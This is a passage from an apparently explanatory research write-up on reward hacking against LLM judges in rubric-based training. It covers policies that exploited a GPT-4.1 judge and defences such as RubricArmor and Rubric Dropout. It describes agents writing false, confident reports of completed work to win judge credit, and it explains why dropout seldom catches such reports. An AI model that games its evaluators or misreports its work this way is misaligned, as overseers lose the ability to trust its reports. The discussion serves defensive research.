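GPT-4.1 judged all of these benchmarks, and the policies in the experiments by Liu and colleagues exploited that same model. There is no sign that the RubricArmor policies did the same, and their lead held after corrections for length and formatting. Yang and colleagues reasonably call this indirect evidence against reward hacking. Stronger evidence would compare the training reward with an independent measure of quality throughout the run, as the dropout experiments did.

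### What would change with agents?

The main evidence on agents comes from tests of prompts that warn a trajectory judge not to trust the agent's thoughts. These warnings helped some judges much more than others, and the tests involved no training. The six safeguards above would be harder to use with agents, and some would probably adapt better than others.

Rubric Dropout may be weak against false reports. If an agent falsely claims to have checked every file, that claim could earn credit on four criteria. At a 50% dropout rate, it would drop all four only about 6% of the time. Block Dropout would help only if the four criteria had similar wording, because it groups criteria by their text, not by the behaviour that satisfies them.

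RubricArmor's approach seems easier to extend to agentic tasks. The attacking model could write a confident report for a task the agent had failed, and the revised rubric could require specific evidence from the tool results. The judge would still have to read those results correctly, which many current judges don't do reliably.

Training a judge on failures would require better labels. Zhao and colleagues could easily produce 20,000 wrong answers by keeping only the first sentence of each solution, which is almost never a complete answer. A failed trajectory with a convincing report is harder to label, except where a program can inspect the outcome, as in the simulated customer-service tasks with a database. Developers could train a judge on such tasks and use it on others, but would need to check that it had learned to compare reports with the record rather than to recognise how a few agents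 write when they fail.
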